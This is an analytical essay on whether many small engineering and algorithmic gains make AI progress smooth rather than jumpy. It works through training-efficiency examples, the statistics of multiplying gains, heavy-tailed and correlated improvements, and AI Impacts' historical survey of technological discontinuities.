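# Accumulated engineering improvements as evidence for continuous AI progress

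## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems improve partly because engineers keep finding small ways to make them cheaper to train and run, such as writing faster code for the chips, splitting work better among thousands of chips, and doing arithmetic with fewer digits. Some forecasters infer from these steady small gains that AI progress as a whole will stay close to its past trends and that a sudden jump is unlikely. Others think the inference fails, either because a few large innovations produced most of the progress or because a single engineering improvement can suddenly make something practical. The research group Epoch AI observes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that many of the fiercest debates in the field depend on software progress, including when AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive and whether automating AI research would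 speed up AI progress.

### One small gain

The AI company Reflection trained Beam, a language model it introduced in 2026, on 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. One operation inside the model, normalization, rescales the numbers passing from layer to layer to keep them within a workable range. Normalization accounts for very little of the arithmetic, but the small program that carried it out occupied so much of each chip that the programs exchanging data with other chips had to wait. Reflection's engineers replaced this program with a different one for the same operation, and each training step became 10% shorter, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

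A step in that run took about three seconds, so the swap saved roughly a third of a second on each of some 470,000 steps, or nearly two days of the whole cluster's time. Reflection finished Beam sooner, though the swap made the model no more capable. It could instead have trained a slightly better model for the same money.

Many gains are smaller than this. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that sped up an important program used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the program took up only about a twentieth of that time.

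### Training runs and how to measure them

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In each step of training, the training program compares these predictions with the actual text, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved them, and adjusts all the parameters at once. Beam's run had about 470,000 steps, each on some 50 million tokens. This phase is called pretraining. Researchers track it with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. In later phases, researchers train the model on tasks such as coding by rewarding success.

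Systems engineering settles how the arithmetic runs on real machines, which that description leaves open. Engineers write kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. They also choose a parallelism scheme, which divides the work among chips. Under data parallelism, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text, while under pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the layers and passes its results on. Engineers decide how many bits each number needs (Reflection mostly used 16, and 32 for the sensitive parts). They also keep the machines running. Beam's run stopped and recovered 103 times. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection relaunched it with fixes to alerts, backups and fault detection, and the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. This gain was larger than the one from the kernel swap, though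 Reflection measured it over only 3.4 days and no single fix explains it.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the number of FLOPs in a run. The usual approximation is six FLOPs per parameter per token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token, so pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

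Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves. It can fall even when each chip does more useful work, if the chip's peak speed is higher. Reflection reports 21% utilization for steady pretraining, while Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3, a 2024 model, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). Reflection's chips had a peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second, compared with 990 trillion for Meta's, so each of Reflection's chips did about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with roughly 375 to 425 trillion for Meta's.

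Researchers measure changes to the learning method itself by their compute-equivalent gain, a concept from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function, f(C), because it can depend on the size of the training run. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute, for example from a factor of 2 in a small experiment to 10 at the frontier.

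By this definition, the Beam kernel swap has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1, since the model needs just as many FLOPs as before. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that systems optimizations in general do not show up in a FLOP count, although they matter just as much for cost. Counting them separately can lead to double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% utilization, buys more, drops to 40% because the bigger cluster is harder to keep busy, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers have increased the cluster's output 1.5-fold, but an observer who already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5 again.

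Multiplying these gains is standard practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective training compute", which it estimates at more than tenfold a year from pretraining.

### Continuity, jumps and speed

Suppose the best AI score on a test has risen by 10 points a year and is now 100. Progress is continuous if the score stays close to its past trend, so that next year's best is, say, 108 or 113. If a single new system scores 210 next year, that is a discontinuity, because it makes eleven years of progress in one year and puts the score ten years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, also measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. In a trend break, the rate of progress changes and stays changed, but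 no score is far out of line with the one before. For example, the scores might run 110, 130, 150, 170, rising twice as fast as they used to.

When something grows exponentially, the size of a jump, measured in years of normal progress, depends heavily on how steep the trend already was. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every eight months. The Beam kernel swap then equals about five weeks of normal progress, and a tenfold saving equals a little over two years. If costs were halving every eight years instead, the same tenfold saving would equal almost 27 years. A fast-moving field can therefore have some very large innovations without a discontinuity of many years.

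Whether progress looks smooth or abrupt also depends on what is plotted, because inputs, measured performance and effects on the world can each change independently. A company can double its computing power in a day by switching on a data centre and get a model only slightly ahead of the trend. Smooth improvements in performance can also have abrupt effects. If an AI agent's reliability on each step of a task rises gradually from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of finishing a hundred-step job without an error rises from 37% to 90%. A firm that requires 90% before handing the job over will do nothing for years and then reorganize within months. Conversely, a new invention need not cause a jump in the outcomes it affects. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths when penicillin was introduced. Two measures of performance can also give different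 results. The same group estimated that nuclear weapons represented about seven thousand years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost is weak.

Progress can be both continuous and fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year while staying exactly on trend. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a forum essay on the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, lists confusing "continuous" with "slow" as the first misconception. It uses "continuous" to mean only that development stays roughly in line with an extrapolation of the past. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise" and distinguishes it from speed. The distinction matters when AI starts to improve AI. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress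 around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it could feel much like one to the people living through it.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the inference from small engineering gains to smooth progress has four premises.

1. There are many possible sources of improvement.
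2. Each improvement is small compared with the total.
3. Improvements arrive steadily and largely independently of one another.
4. Their effects multiply.

On this view, total progress therefore follows a trend, and one large jump is unlikely. Suppose engineers find 24 improvements of 10% each in a year. The combined gain is a factor of 9.8. If they miss two of them, the gain is still a factor of 8.1, and few outsiders notice the difference. If the whole gain depended on one discovery, the year would bring either all of it or none.

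Plenty of evidence supports the premise that improvements come from many sources. Google DeepMind credits its coding agent with a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and a leaner arithmetic circuit for a future chip. A year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a 20% cut in redundant writing in a major database, and compiler changes that reduce the storage software needs by nearly 9%. Some of these improvements help AI only indirectly, but they come from quite different layers of the computing system.

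In a forum exchange, a defender of continuity argued that smooth progress does not require a continuous range of possible designs, only many sources of improvement that can accumulate and that are small once the easy ones are gone. The defender was answering critics who sometimes object that technology does not move through a continuous range of designs. They point out that nobody developed the aeroplane by adjusting a carriage, and that the neural networks behind today's language models are not slightly altered versions of the simplest ones. The defender's example of accumulating improvements was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train one small language model as fast as possible.

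This reply seems right as far as it goes. A new design also tends to start out worse than the mature one it will replace, and people switch when it becomes slightly better, so the record of best performance can change slope at the changeover without jumping. But the reply depends on the gains being small, which is an empirical question.

### Where the argument is open to attack

On the number of sources, Byrnes objects that systems gains have ceilings, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Reflection, at 21% utilization, has less than a fivefold gain left on the same chips at the same precision. New chips and larger models keep creating more optimization work, but much of that work only keeps utilization at its previous level. Step-by-step records of a single training task are the best evidence here because they show how long improvements continue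 when the task stays fixed.

The claim that each gain is small faces two objections. One is that a few innovations account for most of the progress. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, so a step's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the log gains they could reconstruct, at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a correction in how developers balance model size against data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Byrnes quotes, describes a similar spread inside the companies, with frequent gains of about 1.2-fold, some of about twofold, and very occasionally one of about tenfold. One tenfold gain has a larger log share than twelve 1.2-fold gains combined. Controlled experiments,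 in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and retrain the model, provide the most direct evidence on whether a few innovations dominate.

The other objection concerns enabling engineering, which makes an impractical kind of run possible instead of making an existing one cheaper. The early transformer could in principle take in texts of any length, but past a modest length it needed so much memory that the chips sat almost idle, until researchers found versions that needed less. A percentage saving doesn't properly describe such a change. The evidence has to come from case reports, each checked for whether the barrier was overcome at once or over several attempts.

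Steady and independent arrival looks to me like the shakiest premise.

The same agent found all of Google DeepMind's gains listed above, so a better agent could bring many such gains forward together. *InfraRSI* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an AI-driven search raised average utilization across four training workloads from 17.4% to 30.0%, a 1.7-fold improvement, by addressing several bottlenecks jointly. Small gains that arrive in a burst can look like one large gain to outside observers. Frontier models' capability scores and companies' published training-loss figures can show whether such bursts affect the overall trend.

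Improvements overlap, so their gains do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested separately, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. This overlap lowers the total but does not necessarily make it less smooth, so it weakens forecasts of the speed of progress more than it weakens the case for continuity.

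Someone could also accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. When many gains multiply together, the smoothness of the result depends mathematically on how their sizes are distributed. Surveys of past technologies give a rough idea of how often large jumps happen. Both the mathematics and the surveys bear on the long dispute between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over how abruptly AI will surpass people.

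## Theory: when many small gains produce a smooth trend

Suppose engineers make n improvements, each of which multiplies efficiency by some factor g. The total gain is the product

G = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln G = ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln gₙ.

A steady exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so progress is smooth if this sum grows by about the same amount every year. (Real improvements overlap, and their logarithms then add up to somewhat less.)

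Now treat each log gain as an independent random draw with average μ and standard deviation σ, the typical distance of a draw from the average. The expected total is nμ. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, add up when draws are independent, so the total has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by the expected total gives the relative fluctuation:

σ√n ÷ nμ = (σ/μ) ÷ √n.

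The total of n small gains grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only with the square root of n, because larger and smaller gains than average partly cancel. With four times as many gains, the variation is half as large relative to the total.

If a team's improvements are equally likely to be worth 5% or 15%, the expected log total after 25 of them corresponds to a 10.6-fold gain, and the relative fluctuation in that total is just under 10%. At 25 improvements a year, typical luck puts the team about five weeks ahead of or behind schedule. Luck in the timing matters more than luck in the sizes. If the team averages 25 improvements a year but finds them at random times, the fluctuation rises to 22%, or more than eleven weeks.

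The effects of early luck stay in the total, so progress can drift away from the forecast line. The typical deviation, measured in weeks, is twice as large after four years as after one, although it is a smaller share of the time elapsed. The calculation makes large jumps unlikely, but it gives no reason for progress to return to an old forecast line. It also doesn't rule out a trend break, in which the slope itself changes. If AI systems doubled the number of improvements found each month, progress would settle on a steeper line and be just as smooth around it.

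In systems engineering there is also a mechanical reason for most gains to be small. If an operation takes up a share a of the running time and engineers make it k times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/k),

which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a). Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Removing an operation that takes 5% of the time speeds up the program by 5.3% at most, and a tenfold gain from one fix requires an operation that takes at least 90% of the time. Engineers tend to attack the largest bottleneck first, so a mature system has few targets of that size left. A new kind of system may still have one.

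### How much one large step matters

Real gains range far more widely than 5% to 15%. In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that gains of about 1.2x, 2x and occasionally 10x inside AI companies together cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. He doesn't say how often each size occurs, so the example below assumes, only for illustration, thirty gains of 1.2x, five of 2x and one of 10x.

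With these counts, the total gain is 1.2³⁰ × 2⁵ × 10, or about 76,000-fold, and its natural logarithm is 11.24. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the single large step has a log share of 2.30 ÷ 11.24, or about 20%.

| Size of step | Number | Combined log gain | Log share | Share of the variance | Each step in years of progress, at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 30 | 5.47 | 49% | 11% | 0.13 |
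| 2x | 5 | 3.47 | 31% | 28% | 0.5 |
| 10x | 1 | 2.30 | 20% | 61% | 1.7 |

The fifth column assumes that steps of each size arrive at random, independently and at these average rates. The relative fluctuation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared log shares. Squaring gives large steps extra weight, so the tenfold step contributes a fifth of the progress but three-fifths of the variance. The fluctuation is 26%, the same as if there had been about 14 or 15 equal steps instead of 36.

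At fourfold a year, the 36 steps together represent about eight years of progress. A year without a tenfold step brings roughly a threefold gain on average, and a year with one brings roughly thirtyfold. People inside a company would see a large difference between those two years. Yet the tenfold step is worth only 1.7 years of progress at the usual rate, far below the ten-year threshold that surveys of past technologies often use.

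That figure depends on the slope of the trend. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress alone contributed about 1.68x a year, a rate at which a tenfold step equals 4.4 years of progress. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts Amodei's fourfold figure because seven years at anything close to that rate would imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, have brought less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. At 30% a year, a tenfold step equals almost nine years of progress. The estimates cover different things (Amodei's fourfold includes hardware and running efficiency), but they show that what counts as a jump depends on how fast progress is thought to be.

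In a forum exchange about algorithms, one defender of continuity guessed that about 10% of log progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. They guessed that the share from jumps would be even lower for the problems people care about most. The estimate was offhand, and they admitted to limited knowledge of the field. The share also depends on which steps count as big. In the table, big steps account for 20% of the total if only the tenfold step counts and 51% if the twofold steps do too.

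The critic in that exchange was thinking of sorting algorithms. Simple methods of sorting a list of n items take a number of steps that grows with n², while better ones need only about n × log₂ n. The better method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 3 for a list of ten items and about 50,000 for a list of a million. Whether its invention causes a jump in performance therefore depends on how long people's lists are at the time. If they find the method while their lists are short, its advantage grows gradually as the lists get longer. The critic eventually conceded that performance is much more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas.

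*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements in six areas of algorithms research tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. The data were often noisy, and a curve that is smooth over years can still contain a doubling in a single month.

### When averaging fails

Averaging needs many gains to produce a smooth trend, and the number of gains depends on how broadly progress is measured. Progress on a single benchmark may come from three or four ideas, while progress across all uses of AI averages over thousands. Averaging is therefore more helpful for forecasting total output than for forecasting one dangerous ability, since a jump in one narrow field can matter more than its weight in an average suggests.

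A larger workforce finds more improvements, so people sometimes argue that AI progress must be smooth now that so many researchers work on it. But a field with many modest improvements available also attracts many people, because each of them can find one. The size of today's workforce is therefore good evidence about the kind of progress available today and weaker evidence about the next paradigm.

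Rare, very large gains are a more serious problem. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. The relevant tail here is that of the log gains. Suppose multipliers become twenty times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Hundredfold gains would then occur occasionally, but their logarithms are only twice as large as those of tenfold gains, and the 1/√n rule still holds.

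The rule fails if the logarithms have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a log gain larger than x falls only as 1/x^α for some small α. If α is above 2, fluctuations still shrink as 1/√n. If α is 1.5, they shrink as 1/n^(1/3), so making progress ten times smoother takes a thousand times as many gains instead of a hundred. If α is 1 or below, the largest gain makes up a substantial share of the total no matter how many gains there are.

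The illustrative counts in the table fit an α of roughly 1.4. If that pattern continued beyond tenfold, a gain of several thousandfold would occur about once in fifty years. Three invented frequencies cannot establish such a pattern, and Amodei's list stops at tenfold. But a few years of smooth progress could not rule it out either, because a short record is good evidence only about common gains. Even tenfold gains, which occur once in eight years on average, would be absent from 69% of three-year periods.

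Gains can also arrive together because they share a cause, such as a new chip, a better profiling tool or an AI agent that searches for faster code. Let ρ be the correlation between any two log gains. The variance of the total becomes

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Even if ρ is only 0.1, a hundred gains produce a trend about as smooth as nine independent ones would. Adding more gains of the same kind can't make it smoother than ten independent ones would, because the common cause affects them all. Negative correlation can make progress steadier than if the gains were independent. For example, if engineers who fail to fix one bottleneck move straight to another, a failure on one makes success on another more likely.

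A smooth trend can come from a few innovations whose advantage grows with scale, so it does not prove that there were many small gains. Suppose, as Byrnes does, that the transformer was N times more efficient than its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody changed the algorithm in between. An analyst comparing the two designs at each year's scale would record a further tenfold gain over seven years, or 39% a year. If the advantage grows as a power of compute and compute grows exponentially, the measured trend is exactly exponential. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a few such changes. The trend would be continuous, but it would depend on continued growth in compute, and it would not rule out a jump from another invention as large as the transformer.

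### Releases that bundle many gains

Companies find improvements throughout the year but release models only a few times a year, so even steady progress looks like a series of jumps from outside. If the gains add up to a fourfold improvement each year, a company that releases a model every six months will show a doubling each time, and one that releases a model every year will show a fourfold jump.

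A new release brings the public record back up to the trend line. The step reflects only the progress the company has accumulated since its last release, so a release after six months raises the record by six months of progress. A discontinuity would raise the record well above the line. To tell the two apart, an observer has to compare the new model with what the old trend predicted for its release date, because comparing it only with the previous model exaggerates the surprise.

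DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model released in December 2024, shows how the comparison works. The company said the final training run cost about $6 million, which many people saw as a break with the past. Amodei credits the engineers with real innovations, mostly in efficiency, which reached the public together. They found a new way to manage the key-value cache, where a model stores its computations on earlier text, and made further advances with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model on each token.

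Amodei calculates that, at fourfold a year, a model as good as the leading American ones of about a year earlier should cost three to four times less to train. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models, and he puts the difference at another factor of two in compute. A cost about eight times lower would then be normal, so he concludes that the model was on trend at best. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play the model down. His conclusion also depends on his fourfold guess. At 1.68x a year, the expected cost would be only about 3.4 times lower.

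Secrecy makes the steps look larger from outside. If a private project accumulates twenty person-years of work before it announces anything, outsiders see one large jump where its staff saw gradual improvement. This matters for governments and rival companies, which have to respond to what they can observe, even if progress inside the laboratory stays on trend.

### Gains that run out

The averaging argument assumes that improvements keep coming, but systems engineering on a fixed setup can supply only a limited amount. A cluster that runs at 40% utilization can gain at most a factor of 2.5 before it reaches 100%. Moving from 16-bit to 1-bit numbers, if that ever worked without loss, would give at most another factor of 16 on chips whose speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. Together these gains come to at most 40-fold, which engineers would use up in less than three years at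 a rate of fourfold a year.

The gains also shrink as utilization rises. Raising it from 50% to 60% increases output by 20%, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 12.5%, and the last few percentage points are usually the hardest to gain. Byrnes guesses that optimizing one fixed setup might yield a 20-fold gain if the first implementation was careless, and perhaps a threefold gain if engineers start many months later, after the easy fixes have been made.

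A lasting trend therefore needs new setups to optimize. For example, a new generation of chips may support a less precise number format, and engineers then work out how to train with it while losing little quality. Byrnes imagines that this cuts prices by a factor of 1.3 and points out that an outside observer would credit the saving to the hardware, since the new chip performs more operations per dollar. The engineers' work was necessary, but the chip designers made it possible. On this view, the systems trend depends on the hardware trend to continue, and it would flatten soon after hardware did.

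New training methods also create room for gains. Amodei says that in 2024 companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning. Companies spent so little on this stage at first that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million produced very large gains. A company that starts scaling a new method can improve quickly for a while, even if its older methods have stalled.

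Many overlapping S-shaped curves can add up to one smooth trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes continuous progress as a series of logistic curves that merge together, one for each component technology. Each curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off at a ceiling. If each technology takes four years to run its course and a new one starts every year, about four are always under way and the total rises steadily. If instead four start together every four years and each runs its course in one year, the total rises for one year and then stays flat for three. Both cases have the same number of technologies and the same average rate of progress. The first is smoother because its curves are spread out over time, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

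### Smooth inputs and abrupt results

Smooth gains in reliability can have abrupt effects on long tasks, as with the hundred-step job described earlier. If a model fails at each step with probability P, and the failures are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability

S = (1 − P)ⁿ.

At 99% reliability per step, a model finishes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 61% of the time.

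The same formula explains why another measure of the same progress can look smooth. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports time horizons: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* treats that length as a rough count of the subtasks a job requires and P as the share of subtasks the model cannot yet do. Setting S to one half gives

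n = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − P) ≈ 0.69 ÷ P

for small P. A model that fails at 1% of subtasks has a horizon of 69 of them, and one that fails at 0.1% has a horizon of 693. A horizon that grows exponentially therefore means a failure rate that shrinks exponentially.

On this model, success at a fixed task rises less abruptly than the 500-step example suggests. A system's horizon must grow 22-fold, or about four and a half doublings, for its success rate on a task to rise from 10% to 90%. If horizons doubled every six months, that would take more than two years. The change becomes sudden only when someone sets a cut-off, such as a required success rate. A high required success rate also greatly delays the date when a system becomes useful. A system that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time can complete only tasks of about five seconds 99.9% of the time.

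The essay reports that the philosopher Toby Ord fit METR's data reasonably well with a constant failure rate of this kind. However, the steps in real tasks are not independent. A long task that repeats the same few subtasks, or offers several routes to the goal, would be easier than the formula predicts. The need for planning and coordination may make a long task harder.

A simple model that someone proposed on a forum could explain why the failure rate falls exponentially. In this model, when the types of failure are ranked from most common to rarest, each is 10% rarer than the one before. With each release, developers fix the seven most common types that remain. This removes 52% of the remaining failures, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so the horizon roughly doubles. The types that are left follow the same 10% pattern, so the next release roughly doubles the horizon again. The trend doesn't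 depend on lucky and unlucky discoveries averaging out. It is steady because developers have little reason to work on rare failures while common ones are still stopping their systems.

Progress could speed up in this model if developers fixed types of failure faster, or if each fix carried over to more of the others. The exponential result depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If frequencies fell as 1/i², where i is a failure type's rank, the hundredth type would be only a hundred times rarer than the tenth. Fixing seven types per release would then lengthen the horizon by a roughly constant amount each time, so growth would be linear. The model therefore shows how a steady exponential could arise, but it needs independent evidence on how common different failures are. The time-horizon essay offers a different explanation, in which failures fall as a power of the amount of relevant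 training data and developers have increased that data exponentially. The essay predicts that horizon growth will slow when growth in data and compute slows.

Researchers have observed sudden jumps in ability during training. *Continuity Assumptions* describes these as a new class of objection to continuity and distinguishes them from jumps in real time. A model may acquire an ability in a small part of a weeks-long training run, but the public sees only the finished model. A forecast in calendar years therefore depends on how that model compares with earlier ones.

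Some of these jumps may come from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 70% to 95%, and its errors are independent, its score rises from 3% to 60%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show a gradual improvement. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same answers both ways. But the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole number, such as an accountant, and the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that purpose.

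## Surveys of past technologies

The mathematics of averaging does not determine how often very large steps occur, but the history of technology provides evidence. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched records of ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and much else for abrupt progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate in at least one measure. Another 53 events brought smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too unclear to be sure about.

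### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts (2019) reports that its researchers started from about ninety suggestions, many of them sent in response to questions on Facebook and Quora and to a bounty. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished and looked for measures with usable data for the rest. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's article gives 37 in one place).

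The size of each jump was calculated by dividing the gain since the last record by the average yearly gain up to then, and subtracting the years that had passed since that record. A century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once therefore counts as no jump.

Superconductors make a good worked example. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) when physicists discovered the effect in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K, so it had risen by

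(35 − 4.2) ÷ 75 ≈ 0.41 K a year.

In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 K. The gain was worth

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141 years of progress,

and one year had passed, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists a jump of 140 years.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts drew a straight line, but if the record had been growing exponentially, at about 2.9% a year, the ceramic would be only about 34 years ahead. The assumed shape matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that best fits the Royal Navy's largest ships.

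AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and classed jumps of at least a hundred years as large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be plainly out of line with it. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, 14 were both large and robust. The ten events account for all 14, since one event can affect several measures.

### Why the count is an upper bound

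AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it examined (32%). Because it deliberately looked at cases that someone already thought abrupt, it treats this share as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate could still be higher, since the group examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Even in this sample, the average trend had only about one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for 14% of total progress. Most jumps of any size happened after 1800, so the yearly rate may be higher for modern technologies, although better records could explain part of the difference. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate "extremely low", but Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than that, though still uncommon, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't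 looking for them.

Most of the jumps were in the 16 trends that tracked a product's features, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. This mildly supports the continuity argument, because AI companies work hard to improve the main measures of performance. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace leaves open whether effort makes a trend smoother.

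### What caused the ten largest jumps

Grace discusses the likely causes of the ten events, often with some doubt, and they fall roughly into three groups.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | New physics |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | New physics |
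| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 | Size or spending |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 | Size or spending |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Size or spending |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Accumulated engineering |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Accumulated engineering |
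| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Accumulated engineering |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 | Accumulated engineering |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | Accumulated engineering |

Some events fit more than one group. Nuclear weapons required both the discovery of fission and the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The second telegraph cable depended heavily on Cyrus Field, who spent years raising money after the first failed within about a month. The bridge's engineers relied on a new theory that let them build a much thinner deck, and the site, between New York and New Jersey, was unusually valuable.

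The builders of the outsized machines gave up a lot to set their records. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small shell and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows most clearly how ordinary engineering can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have matched that liner about six years early. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both speed and range for sixteen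 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected all the gains in speed at once.

Missiles followed a similar pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be fast to go far. Grace roughly calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest planes to have crossed by then had reached a few hundred. Rockets could therefore improve smoothly for years and still produce an enormous jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

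These cases are precedents for enabling engineering. When a technology must pass a threshold before it counts at all, small gains add up to a jump. A forecaster who watches only the headline record will miss the progress towards the threshold.

Some famous inventions, by contrast, hardly changed the trends in their fields. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, and stayed on much the same path afterwards, although the gin is reputed to have transformed the industry. AI Impacts estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, but the data are too patchy for the jump to count as robust. People also kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths, perhaps because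 doctors already had an effective, though much more unpleasant, drug for the disease.

Large jumps often coincided with a sharp change in a trend's growth rate. Grace counts 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity, for example, rose by 0.41 K a year before the change and by 5.7 K a year after it. Grace presents this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

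### Image recognition, chess and Go

Two of the surveyed trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the error rate in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the labels wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained with fast code for graphics chips, got only 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years by the reciprocal of the error rate.

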